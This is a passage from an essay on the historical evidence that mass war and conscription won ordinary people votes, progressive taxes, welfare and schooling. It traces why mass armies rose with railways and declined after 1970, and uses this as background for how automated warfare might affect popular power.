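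A ruler who hires mercenaries can avoid relying on his own people to fight. Stokes-Avery's *Sacrifice, Citizenship, and Democratic Power* summarizes the sociologist Miguel Centeno's work on Latin America, where elites feared the power ordinary people would gain from bearing arms and often hired foreigners instead. When national security was in danger, the standard response was to use the army to control the population. Paraguay's total mobilization in the War of the Triple Alliance was perhaps the only exception on a European scale.

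Ticchi and Vindigni argue instead that Latin America's wars were too limited for defeat to threaten elites much, so concessions were not worth making. Low danger and available substitutes lead to the same outcome in the worked example and are hard to tell apart in history, but the difference matters for automated war. If only low danger kept Latin American elites from sharing power, fierce competition between great powers should still protect ordinary people, but it may not if those elites could also manage without them as soldiers.

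## Did mass war bring votes, taxes on the rich and equal rights?

Ticchi and Vindigni drew their evidence from a few countries. Researchers have since compared many more countries, covering two centuries of history. Mass war was associated with much heavier taxes on the rich, and it made governments more likely to give poorer men the vote. The evidence for other gains is less consistent, and several gains disappeared within a generation.

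### Conscripts and the vote

Nathan Toronto has recorded which countries relied on conscription and when, and Adam Przeworski and his collaborators have recorded when countries widened the vote. Combining these records with a list of wars that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year makes it possible to test whether mass war brought votes between 1817 and 2000. Only places where some men still lacked the vote are informative, which leaves 1,371 of 9,480 country-years (one country in one year). In those years, governments extended the vote to poorer men 47 times, first in Portugal in 1834 and last in Brazil in 1985.

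A country without conscription had about a 1.5 percent chance of extending the male vote in a given year, whether or not it was at war. With conscription, the chance was 11.9 percent in wartime and 2.3 percent in peacetime, though the peacetime difference between countries with and without conscription could easily be luck. These estimates account for income, growth, urbanization, rural inequality and revenue from oil and minerals. The pattern also holds when comparing different years in the same country.

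Conscription had no such link with reforms that gave the vote only to women. That fits the idea that the vote was a reward for fighting, since hardly any country drafted women. But conscription did not make autocracies more likely to become democracies, even right after a war, and it did not protect democracies from coups. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, but its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

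So conscripts gained something specific, and only when they were in danger of being killed. The estimate is rough because it rests on 47 events, only some of them in wartime. It also covers changes in the law, not how much influence the vote gave people once they had it.

### Prussia's welfare and Britain's ballots

Germany shows how much that last point matters. In 1871, just after the Franco-Prussian War, the new empire required military service of all men and gave the vote to all men over 25, so on paper men got the vote in exchange for service. But Ticchi and Vindigni classify the empire as an autocracy until the end of the First World War. Prussia controlled the upper house, the Bundesrat, which held the real power, and a three-tiered voting system kept landowners and industrialists in control of Prussia.

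They argue that Prussia's rulers used social reforms to get their soldiers to fight harder. After Napoleon crushed the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, the government abolished serfdom the following year, created elected town councils, and in 1814 made all Prussian men liable for five years in the standing army and fourteen in the militia. In the 1880s Bismarck added compulsory insurance against sickness and accidents, and then pensions. By the end of the century Germany had the most comprehensive social insurance in the world, but its voters still could not remove the government. This matches the model's prediction that an elite in extreme danger gives benefits but keeps power.

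The end of serfdom in Prussia fits the theory well, since it came within a year of a military disaster and alongside reform of the army. Russia also freed its serfs after a defeat. Alexander II did so in 1861, after losing the Crimean War, and the state later moved to mass conscription. Bismarck's insurance laws fit less well, because they came in peacetime, almost seventy years after the conscription law, and he had an obvious domestic motive. He wanted to win workers away from the socialists, whose organizations he had banned in 1878.

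Britain extended the vote, while Prussia introduced welfare. Parliament widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, after which about 60 percent of adult men could vote. Britain had no mass army in those years, so the need for conscripts cannot explain these reforms, and Ticchi and Vindigni accept that other causes drove them. The First World War mattered for the last step. Britain mobilized 6.2 million men between 1914 and 1918, about 13 percent of its population, and introduced conscription in 1916. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 then removed the property requirements for men and raised the number of voters from 8 million to 21 million. David Lloyd George, who was prime minister in 1918, later wrote that conscription had shown the country the injustice of making men risk their lives for a policy they had no say in.

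The contrast between Britain and Germany is less clear than the theory requires. Britain introduced old-age pensions in 1908 and national insurance in 1911, before it had conscripts to reward. Germany's rulers did eventually offer electoral reform, when the Kaiser promised at Easter 1917 to replace Prussia's three-tiered voting system after the war. Ticchi and Vindigni suggest that he might have kept his word if Germany had won. That seems optimistic, since conservatives in the Prussian parliament were still voting the reform down in the spring of 1918, with the war at its height.

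### Women's votes, and countries that stayed out of the war

Some of the history of women's suffrage suggests that war work brought rights. The British act of 1918 gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property test, largely in recognition of their part in the war effort. In the United States, Woodrow Wilson told the Senate in September 1918 that women's suffrage was essential to winning the war. Suffragists had warned that women might do less for the war effort without the vote.

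The Senate rejected the amendment the next day, two votes short of the majority it needed. Congress passed it only in June 1919, when the government no longer needed women in munitions factories. Ticchi and Vindigni's model could explain this as a wartime promise that politicians kept afterwards. But it is hard to see why they kept it, since few Americans in 1919 expected another great war soon.

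France drafted roughly a fifth of its population in the First World War and relied heavily on women in its arms factories, yet French women did not get the vote until the end of the Second World War. The lower house approved women's suffrage in 1919, but the Senate voted it down in 1922. New Zealand, by contrast, had given women the vote in 1893 without any war.

Another problem is that four of the countries that first set Ticchi and Vindigni thinking about war and democracy were neutral in the First World War. They list Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands among the states that adopted universal suffrage during or just after the war. The theory might stretch to cover these countries, since they kept conscripts under arms in case of invasion, but their soldiers did not face the dangers of the trenches. In Sweden, conservatives in the upper house had blocked full suffrage for years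 and gave way in December 1918, a few weeks after revolution broke out in Germany. They may have been more concerned about that revolution than about their own conscripts.

Canada comes closest to an open trade of votes for military support. In 1917 the government needed conscripts, but many Canadians opposed conscription. The Military Voters Act gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including female nurses, Indigenous soldiers and recruits under 21. A companion law gave the vote to the wives, mothers and sisters of soldiers, who were likely to support conscription. It also took the vote from conscientious objectors and many citizens born in enemy countries, who were likely to oppose it. The government won the election that December.

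### The conscription of wealth

The best evidence of large-scale concessions concerns taxes. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage 2015) covers the top rate of income tax in 20 countries between 1800 and 2013. For most of the nineteenth century, these countries had very low top rates or no income tax. During the First World War, the top rate rose from 7 to 77 percent in the United States and from 2 to 50 percent in France, according to figures quoted by Michigan Radio. Some countries raised it above 90 percent during the Second World War.

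Using five-year data, Scheve and Stasavage compare each country with itself over time and find that mass mobilization for war is associated with a rise of about 17 percentage points in the top tax rate. The figure is about 15 when they instead account for the tax rate five years earlier. They detect no increase from universal male suffrage. *The Conscription of Wealth*, an earlier article (Scheve and Stasavage 2010), compared countries that took part in the First World War with countries that did not, and also linked participation to higher top tax rates.

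Inheritance taxes followed the same pattern. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage compared changes in rates from 1816 to 2000 between countries that mobilized for war and those that did not, and between countries that extended the vote and those that did not. They found very strong evidence that rates rose more with mobilization, but little evidence that they rose more with wider suffrage. Because even a weak state can collect a tax when someone dies, this result makes it less likely that newly democratic governments wanted to tax the rich earlier but lacked the officials to do it.

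A general rise in taxes would not be much of a concession. The figures below show the share of income that people at different income levels in Britain paid in all taxes combined. Scheve and Stasavage take them from work by Findlay Shirras and Laszlo Rostas.

| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £500 | 4.4% | 10.2% | 5.6% | 18.4% |
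| £2,000 | 4.9% | 24.0% | 18.0% | 40.5% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 90.7% |

In Britain before the First World War, someone with £50,000 a year paid only a slightly larger share of their income in tax than someone with £100. By 1918 the rich person's share was five times as large. It was higher still in 1937, although by then the country was rearming.

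In Scheve and Stasavage's view, war led to heavy taxes on the rich because the public came to accept an argument about fairness. If the state takes poor men's lives and leaves rich men's fortunes alone, it treats citizens unequally, and a heavy tax on wealth makes up for some of that. Governments' need for money doesn't explain the taxes, they argue, because the countries in the worst financial trouble did not tax the rich the most, and some governments raised top rates just after the fighting had ended. Britain and the United States, which suffered little destruction of property, also responded as strongly as France.

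In Canada, too, the government proposed an income tax only after announcing conscription. It had begun the war with volunteers and paid for it with tariffs, taxes on consumption and debt. As late as April 1917 the finance minister rejected an income tax. In May the government announced conscription. Unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth" as well, and in July the government introduced an income tax bill. By the autumn election, both main parties were promising to make the wealthy contribute.

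This account differs from the bargaining model in the previous section, where soldiers' gains depend on how much their refusal to serve would matter. New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* points out that for Scheve and Stasavage, the politics of taxing the rich is a matter of rhetoric and depends on which fairness arguments people find convincing. The two accounts are hard to separate in the data, and Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, objects that comparisons of national tax rates cannot isolate the mechanism at all. Both accounts, though, depend on many people making a sacrifice that the rich do not share, so a war that required little of most citizens would weaken both the argument from fairness and the threat to refuse.

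Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that the rich have their own reason to resist higher taxes, because they expect a war to cost them part of their wealth. Using data on up to 18 countries, they find that mass war raises the burden on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it.

Political institutions also seem to matter, though the evidence depends on the method. When Scheve and Stasavage compare each country with itself, they estimate that mobilization raised the top rate by about 24 points where elections were competitive and by about 1 point where they were not. Their other method gives about 16 and 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Scheve says in an interview with Stanford FSI, *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, that democracies responded much more strongly, but only the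 first method clearly supports this.

### What rulers gave without sharing power

Rivalry can also lead a ruler to invest in people who have no say in the decision. Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in *Education and Military Rivalry* (2019), studied primary schooling in European countries over about 150 years and in a larger group of countries after 1945. Governments expanded schooling more when they faced military threats, and the response was stronger in democracies. Democracy by itself was associated with less investment in schools.

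Mass schooling changed ordinary people's lives, but they didn't need to bargain for it. A literate recruit can read orders and maintain a rifle, and a school can teach him to love his country before he joins the army. Governments also made attendance compulsory, which suggests that schooling wasn't a concession to popular demands. The finding therefore gives more support to the view that rival states need capable people than to the view that such people can make demands. It also suggests that a ruler who no longer needed capable soldiers and workers would have one less reason to educate people.

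The Soviet Union took some 34 million people into its armed forces during the Second World War, and about 27 million soldiers and civilians died. No state in the war needed its population more, and the regime made some concessions. In 1943 Stalin allowed the Russian Orthodox Church to elect a patriarch again, and officials tolerated peasants enlarging their private plots. Many peasants hoped that victory would end collective farming.

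The regime also relied heavily on force. Military courts sentenced more than 150,000 Soviet soldiers to death, and special units behind the front stopped men who retreated. In May 1944 the police deported the Crimean Tatars, and the army discharged its Tatar soldiers and exiled them too. After the victory, the state took back land from the enlarged plots and ended the payments that went with military medals. A 1940 law that made it a crime to leave a job without permission stayed in force until 1956. Soviet citizens had had the right to vote since 1936, but in elections with only one candidate.

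Harsh punishments, which Ticchi and Vindigni leave out of their model, can achieve this, but they are only part of the explanation. Germany was fighting a war of enslavement and extermination in the east, so Soviet soldiers had reason to fight hard whatever Stalin offered. When an enemy threatens everyone's life, a ruler has to do much less to win cooperation.

Nazi Germany was more generous to those it counted as its own people. It paid soldiers' families well, partly with what it took from occupied countries, but gave them no political voice. Neither dictatorship is evidence that needing millions of people forces a ruler to share power with them.

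### Black Americans in three wars

A state can need the service of people it treats as lesser citizens and still reward them poorly. About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army in the American Civil War. Republicans argued that their service had earned them the vote, and the Fifteenth Amendment, which Congress passed in 1869, barred states from denying it because of race. From 1890 onward, southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to take the vote away again. Louisiana had more than 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. Congress and the courts let this happen at a time when the country did not need a mass army.

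Nearly 400,000 Black Americans served in the First World War. They came home to the white mob violence of 1919 and gained almost nothing in law. Black Americans gained more during the Second World War. In 1941 the labor leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to bring tens of thousands of protesters to Washington, and Franklin Roosevelt responded by banning racial discrimination in defense industries. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled against the white primary, which had shut Black voters out of the only southern elections that mattered. Arthur Krock of the *New York Times* thought the shared sacrifices of the war had changed the Court's position, but he was inferring the judges' motives.

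In *The Unsteady March* (1999), Philip Klinkner and Rogers Smith argue that Black Americans made real progress only when three conditions were met together: the country needed them in large numbers for a major war, it was fighting an enemy that led American leaders to stress equality and democracy, and a protest movement at home was strong enough to press for change. All three were present in 1941, but in 1919 the war was already over and organized protest was weaker.

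Ronald Krebs doubts that military service alone wins rights. In *Fighting for Rights* (2006) he compared Black Americans with Arab citizens of Israel, most of whom do not serve in the army, although the Druze do. He argues that governments can praise a minority's soldiers and still ignore its demands. Service helps when it lets a group phrase its claims in terms that leaders cannot publicly reject, and whether it does so depends on how the country already talks about citizenship. The Druze could appeal to a widely shared belief that those who defend the state deserve equal treatment. Black veterans could make a similar appeal, but white politicians often found ways to refuse without embarrassment.

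Klinkner and Smith give wartime need a larger role than Krebs does, but in both accounts a minority has to turn its service into political pressure. Klinkner and Smith also derive their three conditions from only three wars, and with hindsight one can usually find a missing condition where progress failed.

### Professional armies, conquest and defeat

Before the French Revolution, war often took political rights away. Downing compares European states and argues that severe military danger destroyed medieval assemblies. Brandenburg's estates, an assembly that represented mainly the nobility and towns, had controlled the ruler's taxes. During the later seventeenth century the ruler built a permanent army, collected money for it without the estates' consent and broke their power. Poland kept its assembly but never built an army to match its neighbours', and they eventually divided the country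 among themselves.

A substitute for a population's cooperation removes a ruler's reason to make concessions, but it also removes a reason to coerce, which may benefit people who already have rights. Sweden fought on a huge scale in the Thirty Years' War, but took so much from occupied German territory that it hardly needed to raise taxes at home. For Downing, this is part of the reason Swedish constitutional government survived the war. The foreign money spared Swedes the kind of pressure that crushed the estates of Brandenburg. Parliament surrendered most of its power to the king only from 1680, after the great period of conquest.

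*War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) provides the best recent statistical support for Tilly's account of this period. It matches records of conflicts with maps of European borders between 1490 and 1790, and finds that war was strongly linked to the territorial expansion of the great powers. Scott Abramson, who assembled the border data, had found that the average state was not growing and had credited trade and economic conditions with shaping Europe's states. Cederman and colleagues reply that he never linked changes in territory to particular conflicts. Their study does not test whether citizens gained from war.

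Winning a war may matter more than mobilizing for it. *Bringing War Back In*, by Schenoni, argues that preparing for war builds up armies and bureaucracies, but that the war's outcome determines what happens to them afterwards. Victory strengthens the coalition that fought the war. Defeat discredits the politicians and officers who built the war machine, and the state weakens for decades.

Paraguay is the clearest example of why Schenoni gives a war's outcome more weight than the mobilization for it. Before the war of 1864 to 1870 against Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay, Paraguay had the stronger state. It mobilized totally, more heavily than its enemies, and came close to forcing them to surrender after the battle of Curupaití, but it lost. By the end of the century, Argentina had an effective government and literacy rates twice as high as Paraguay's. Most of the gap between them opened in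 the decades after the war, and it has lasted.

This argument is about state capacity, the ability to enforce rules and deliver services, and it does not automatically apply to political rights. Germany's defeat in 1918, for example, discredited the rulers who had resisted equal suffrage, and the republic that replaced them introduced it. But the outcome of a war does affect whether anyone is left to keep a wartime promise, and Ticchi and Vindigni's model assumes that the elite who made the promise will still be in charge.

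### Fear of revolution and divided elites

If mass armies do not explain Britain's nineteenth-century reforms, fear of revolution might, as Acemoglu and Robinson argue. There is good evidence for this in the case of one reform, the Reform Act of 1832. Vesperoni and Wärneryd cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, who found that the "Swing riots" of 1830 and 1831, a wave of rural unrest in England, affected the Act. Przeworski compared suffrage extensions in many countries and also concluded that the main cause was the threat of revolution.

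Finland, then part of the Russian Empire, had no mass army of its own, yet it gave every adult man and woman the vote in 1906 after a general strike. By 1910, 45 percent of its whole population could vote, compared with 18 percent in Britain and 8 percent in Italy.

Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that elites might want a wider franchise even if nobody threatened them. When few people can vote, politicians can win by giving favors to small groups. As the electorate grows, favors become too expensive, and politicians do better by promising things that everyone can use, such as clean water and sewers. Members of the elite who lose out under the old system may therefore vote to widen the franchise. This argument fits Britain's fast-growing and filthy industrial cities well, but it explains less about 1918, when Parliament added 13 million voters at once.

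Vesperoni and Wärneryd's own theory, that elites extend the vote to get more military spending, rests partly on a speech by Benjamin Disraeli. In 1872 he said the 1867 reform had been based on confidence that working-class people were proud of the empire and wanted to maintain it. He was speaking at a Conservative banquet five years after the reform, when his party badly needed working-class votes, so the speech is rather weak evidence of why Parliament passed it.

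The data on conscription help somewhat in judging whether governments granted reforms as a reward for service or out of fear of revolt. Soldiers are most dangerous to their own government when a war ends and they come home with military training. If fear of them had been the main cause, conscription should have led to broad democratic reform after wars. No such pattern appears, while the link between conscription and votes for men fits a reward for service. This evidence is not decisive, because the wartime estimates also include reforms in the year after a war, and transitions to democracy are rare.

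The two causes often came together. The Russian and German revolutions of 1917 and 1918 began among people worn out by mass war, and mutinous soldiers and sailors decided both. A government that needs a mass army has to arm and train people it may later fear. Still, the rival explanations explain much of the history. Much of the widening of the vote before 1914 happened without a mass war, so ordinary people have had sources of political power other than their usefulness as soldiers.

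### How often gains followed, and how long they lasted

If the 11.9 percent annual chance stayed the same throughout a four-year war, a country fighting with conscripts would have about a 40 percent chance of extending the male vote, compared with about 6 percent for a country without them. So a conscript war made the reform far more likely, although it still usually did not happen.

Women and working-class men in Britain kept the votes they had gained, as did women in the United States and Canada. But in Italy, Germany and Japan, autocracy soon made the new votes worthless. Tax increases faded more slowly. In Scheve and Stasavage's second model, 79 percent of a change in the top rate carries over into the next five-year period. At that pace, about 6 of the 15 percentage points that a mass war added would remain after another twenty years.

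Britain, Canada and the United States, where the vote lasted, already had elected legislatures before the war that could refuse a government money. They also had parties, unions and newspapers through which people could demand something in return for their sacrifices. Italy had a parliament too, so having one did not guarantee that the vote would last. But these earlier institutions would explain why conscription was associated with wider suffrage and not with transitions to democracy, and why the Soviet Union could take back most of what it had given despite its desperate need for soldiers. The abolition of serfdom is the main exception, since it lasted in both Prussia and Russia without any parliament to defend it. For the most part, mass war extended existing political rights to more people, and it rarely created such rights where nobody had them.

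## Why mass armies came and went, and what citizens kept afterwards

The great powers fielded armies of millions for only about a century. Technology helped make such armies possible and later made them less useful. The decades since about 1970 are the nearest precedent for AI, because by then several rich countries no longer needed most of their people as soldiers.

### How railways fed armies of millions

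A soldier can walk to a battle, but he cannot carry all the food and ammunition he will need there. Wagons helped only a little, because the horses that pulled them also had to eat, so armies took much of their food from the country they marched through. Napoleon's armies, famous for their speed, had to move fast or starve once they had eaten everything nearby. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, argue that before the railway no state could have kept an army of millions alive, however many men it recruited.

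France made the first major military use of railways in 1859, against Austria in Italy. The telegraph then let commanders direct much larger forces. In 1918 an American writer, Henry Adams Bellows, reckoned that steam had made moving and feeding a hundred men as easy as moving and feeding one had been a century earlier.

Bigger armies also changed whom governments recruited. Earlier conscription mostly took the poor, and until 1872 a Frenchman with money could pay someone to serve in his place. Most European powers did not make the middle classes serve until the late nineteenth century, when they wanted more men than the poor alone could supply. From then on, the men governments sent to war included many with education, money and political connections.

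Later advances in transport and communications made mass armies less useful. With gyroscopes, radar, lasers and satellites, a military could hit a target from far away, so it had less reason to send large numbers of men near the target, and doing so became more dangerous. In the late 1970s Soviet planners began to fear that American precision weapons would wreck their main war plan, a rapid push west across Europe by a mass army.

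### Testing the dates 1789, 1859 and 1970

To test this explanation, Onorato and colleagues collected army sizes and populations for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They compared only years in which a power was at war, which left 443 observations. The average wartime army grew from 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. As a share of the population, though, it stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 percent for the first three centuries, then roughly doubled to 3.4 percent in the twentieth.

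Their first test looks for jumps at three dates: 1789, when the French Revolution began; 1859, for railways; and 1970, when cruise missiles were becoming an effective weapon. In simplified form, they estimate

army = the country's usual level + a × (from 1789) + b × (from 1859) + c × (from 1970)

Each bracketed term is 0 before its date and 1 from then on, so each effect adds to the earlier ones. The table gives the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

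| Change starting in | Soldiers | Share of population, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | −24,000 (138,000) | +0.3 (0.2) |
| 1859 | +2,031,000 (545,000) | +2.1 (0.4) |
| 1970 | −1,166,000 (448,000) | −2.0 (0.6) |

The share of people serving in the military rose after 1859, then fell almost all the way back after 1970. The number of soldiers also fell after 1970, but by less than it had risen, because populations had grown.

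The estimate for 1789 is surprising, because many scholars trace the mass army to the French Revolution and its idea of a "nation in arms". Even in France, the change was fairly modest. The army reached 732,000 men in 1794, twice its 1747 peak, but that was only 2.7 percent of the population, and the share fell back to 1.4 percent by 1797. In 1918 the share was about 16 percent. Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, still treat the revolutionary and Napoleonic wars as having changed the nature of warfare. They may be right, since the aims and tactics of war can change without armies taking a much larger share of the population.

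Many things changed around 1859 and 1970, so Onorato and colleagues also measure the technologies directly. An extra thousand kilometers of railway is associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after they account for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time. Once they account for railways, the jump in army size at 1859 almost disappears. The jump in the share of the population serving in the army shrinks only from 2.1 to 1.2 percentage points, so track length explains less than half of it. Literacy, which they use as a proxy for nationalism, is associated with larger armies only where the railway network was extensive. It seems that nationalism could enlarge armies only once railways could supply them.

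The link could also run the other way if governments planning large wars built railways for them. In a draft from February 2012, Onorato and colleagues tried to rule this out with an *instrument*, a variable that predicts a country's railways but should not affect its army in any other way. They used the density of railways in nearby countries that were not great powers, such as Belgium and Switzerland for the European powers, and Canada and Mexico for the United States. Railway technology spread across regions, so neighbors' railways could predict a great power's own, but Belgium did not lay track to help Germany raise an army. The instrument predicted track length well, with F-statistics of 60 and 26 in the two versions of the test, where 10 is a common minimum. The estimated effect rose to between 70,000 and 75,000 soldiers per thousand kilometers of track.

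These figures make the instrument look more convincing than it is. Factories, schools and telegraph lines spread across the same regions at about the same time as railways, and they could have enlarged armies too. In the draft, using the instrument made the estimate for the share of the population serving suspiciously large, about six times the estimate without it. The July 2013 version drops the instrument and relies on research by Dan Bogart, who found that governments expecting war tended to nationalize their railways but, with a few exceptions, did not build more track.

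The evidence that precision weapons ended the mass army is much weaker. Great powers with cruise missiles put about 1.3 percentage points less of their population in uniform during wars, or about 3 points less after accounting for population, income and other factors. The estimated drop in soldiers varies even more, from 427,000 to more than 3 million, and the higher figure exceeds the average wartime army of the twentieth century. Onorato and colleagues acknowledge that few great-power wars have taken place since 1970, and that the link disappears if they leave out both world wars. They get similar results when they replace cruise missiles with nuclear weapons, so we cannot tell from their data whether armies needed fewer men or the great powers no longer dared to fight each other. They also ran a test that finds the largest breaks in the data without being given dates in advance. Only Britain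 had a long enough unbroken record, and the test identified 1914 and 1954. The second date is too early for effective cruise missiles but fits nuclear weapons quite well.

Participation ratios have fallen enormously, whatever the cause. The French peak in this table follows from Onorato and colleagues' data, and the other figures are rounded estimates based on troop numbers and populations.

| Country | Peak share of the population in uniform | Share today |
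|---|---|---|
| France | 16% (1918) | 0.3% |
| Germany | 12% (1943) | 0.2% |
| Britain | 10% (1945) | 0.2% |
| United States | 9% (1945) | 0.4% |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 7% (1945) | about 1% |

China has the largest armed forces in the world, with about 2 million people, but that is only about one in 700 of its population.

Rivalry itself may have helped spread this decline. Onorato and colleagues find that great powers put more of their people in uniform when neighboring great powers did the same. A state whose rivals have small armies has less reason to keep a large one, even if the rivalry is just as bitter.

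### Orwell's rule about cheap weapons

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the English writer George Orwell proposed a simpler connection between weapons and popular power. He argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers "inherently tyrannical", and considered longbows, muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic. Almost anyone could make a musket, which in his view helped the American and French revolutions succeed. Rifles were more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight back against stronger states.

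Orwell thought the important question about the atomic bomb was how hard it was to make. If it had been as cheap as a bicycle, he thought, it might have ended the centralized police state, or perhaps civilization. Since only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort, he expected two or three super-states to divide the world, tacitly agree never to use the bomb on each other, and rule over people who had lost all power to revolt. He called this a permanent "cold war" and feared it would be as stable as the slave empires of antiquity.

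Orwell was right about the cold war and the tacit agreement. But Britain, France and the United States built nuclear weapons and remained democracies. Guerrillas with rifles and grenades helped drive France out of Vietnam and Algeria, although France had far more of the weapons he called tyrannical. As the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell’s 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out, Orwell also did not consider what would happen if a super-state collapsed. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, which were useless against crowds in its own cities. AI weapons may differ, because a small armed drone can pick out one person in a crowd.

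Orwell's rule also fits the Second World War rather badly. Tanks and bombers dominated the fighting and were very expensive, but it took millions of people to build, fuel, repair and operate them. Britain remained a democracy, and three months before the essay appeared it elected the Labour government that went on to create the National Health Service. The price of a weapon therefore seems to matter less than how many people a state needs to make and use it. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a recent forum post, is closer to this view, attributing the return of democracy in modern times partly to gunpowder, which gave large numbers of men an advantage over armored knights.

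### What survived the end of conscription

Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, and the United States ended the draft in 1973. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had explained why conscription suits large armies. Paying millions of soldiers a normal wage would take taxes high enough to damage the economy, whereas a government can afford to hire a small force. Technology was only part of the reason for the change. Richard Nixon had promised in his 1968 campaign to end the draft, which the Vietnam War had made deeply unpopular. Onorato and colleagues also find no reliable link between cruise missiles and how states recruit.

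Most of western Europe kept conscription until the Soviet Union had gone. The Netherlands stopped calling men up in the 1990s, France in 2001, Italy in 2005 and Germany in 2011, though some European countries have since brought conscription back. Where conscription ended this late, the need for soldiers and the danger from a rival faded together, so it is hard to know which mattered for people's rights. Britain and the United States are better test cases, because Britain faced the Soviet Union without conscripts for three decades and the United States did so for nearly two.

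Neither the United States nor Britain took the vote away from anyone when it ended conscription. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while the draft was still running, and supporters argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The last American was drafted more than half a century ago, and 18- to 20-year-olds still have that right. Britain lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, nine years after its last call-up, so the reform there did not depend on conscription. Costa Rica abolished its army altogether in 1948 and has held competitive elections ever since.

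Welfare states survived too. Public social spending in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, rose from about 15 percent of GDP in 1980 to about 21 percent in the early 2020s. These figures rule out a general collapse in social spending, but they are poor evidence that ordinary people were gaining power, because much of the increase paid for pensions and health care as populations aged.

Heavy taxes on the rich, the concession most closely tied to mass war, did not last as well. The top rate of American income tax was 70 percent when the draft ended and 28 percent fifteen years later, and it is now 37 percent. Britain cut its top rate on earnings from 83 to 40 percent between 1979 and 1988. These cuts are consistent with the idea that the rich had paid high rates to make up for conscripts' sacrifices, since by then few voters could remember making any. But Sweden and Germany also cut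 their top rates while they still had conscription, and governments had other reasons to cut taxes, such as weak growth and fear that capital would move abroad.

### Wars that ask little of voters

The United States last introduced a tax to pay for a war in 1968. Kreps and Rao (2021), in *The Modern State*, trace how American governments came to avoid such taxes. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, 70 percent of Americans told Gallup pollsters they were willing to pay more tax for military operations, and taxes eventually paid for the whole war. As the fighting dragged on without a clear goal, support for new taxes collapsed. Lyndon Johnson learned from this and put off a tax for Vietnam as long as he could, because he thought a debate about the war's cost would kill his social programs. In 2009, three members of Congress proposed an income surtax to pay for the war in Afghanistan,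 arguing that only military families were sacrificing anything. Both parties opposed it. The government had already cut taxes under George W. Bush and borrowed the money for Afghanistan and Iraq, according to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable How Are America’s Wars Financed*.

Kreps and Rao argue that taxpayers who feel the cost of a war watch it closely and press leaders to end it, and that borrowing removes this pressure. Adam Smith made a similar complaint in 1776, writing that people far from the fighting enjoyed reading about it in the newspapers. *Borrowing Support for War* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2017) used experiments in the United States and Britain to compare support for wars funded by taxes and wars funded by debt. Support was around 15 percent lower with taxes, whichever party people favored, according to Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods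 and Public Support for War*.

Kreps and Rao argue that democracies drew heavily on their citizens for war, and answered to them for it, only from about 1850 to 1950. That would make the mass bargain an exception in history. But their evidence comes mainly from small wars. A country can easily borrow for a war that costs a percent or two of its income each year, but a long war against another great power could cost twenty times as much. The public also turned against the Iraq war without paying a special tax for it, and voters punished the Republicans in the congressional elections of 2006.

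Caverley, in *Democratic Militarism*, puts more of the responsibility on voters. Capital-intensive warfare, which relies on expensive equipment and few soldiers, lets a democracy fight by mobilizing wealth instead of people. In an interview with Holland (2014), in *Does Rising Inequality Make a Democracy More Warlike?*, Caverley described such a war as "an exercise in check-writing". Someone else can then pay most of the bill. The theory centers on the median voter, the one in the middle of the income scale, who earns less than the average because a few very high incomes pull the average up. If everyone pays the same tax rate, military spending of G per person costs this voter

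G × (median income / average income)

Suppose the median income is two-thirds of the average. Military spending of $300 per person then costs the median voter $200, and if inequality grows until the ratio is one-half, it costs $150. With progressive taxes the cost is lower still. Inequality doesn't lighten the burden of a draft in the same way, because a poor family's son is as likely to die as a rich one's, and probably more so. The median voter should therefore want more weapons and fewer conscripts, and be willing to use force for smaller gains.

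Caverley cites polls suggesting that many voters felt little personal effect from their countries' wars. In 2011, after a decade of fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq, half of Americans said the wars had made very little difference to their lives. In 1957, 51 percent of French respondents called the war in Algeria the country's most important problem, but only 9 percent called it their own family's most important problem. France was using conscripts at the time, but gave much of the dangerous work to Algerian recruits and professional soldiers. So governments could protect voters from a war even while using conscripts.

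The theory assumes that the median voter makes the rich pay. Lake, Coyne and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12*, point out that studies of other kinds of government spending give this idea little support. Ordinary earners pay payroll and sales taxes, the rich influence politicians with money, and most voters don't follow foreign policy closely. Lake adds that the opposite is probably true in an autocracy, where the rulers can tax the poor or conscript them.

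In Caverley's account, voters remain in charge, and capital-intensive war is a good deal for them because they gain safety and money. But if the rich pay for a war and a small professional force fights it, the government doesn't need much from the median voter except approval, so voters may lose leverage.

### Why the vote outlasted the mass army

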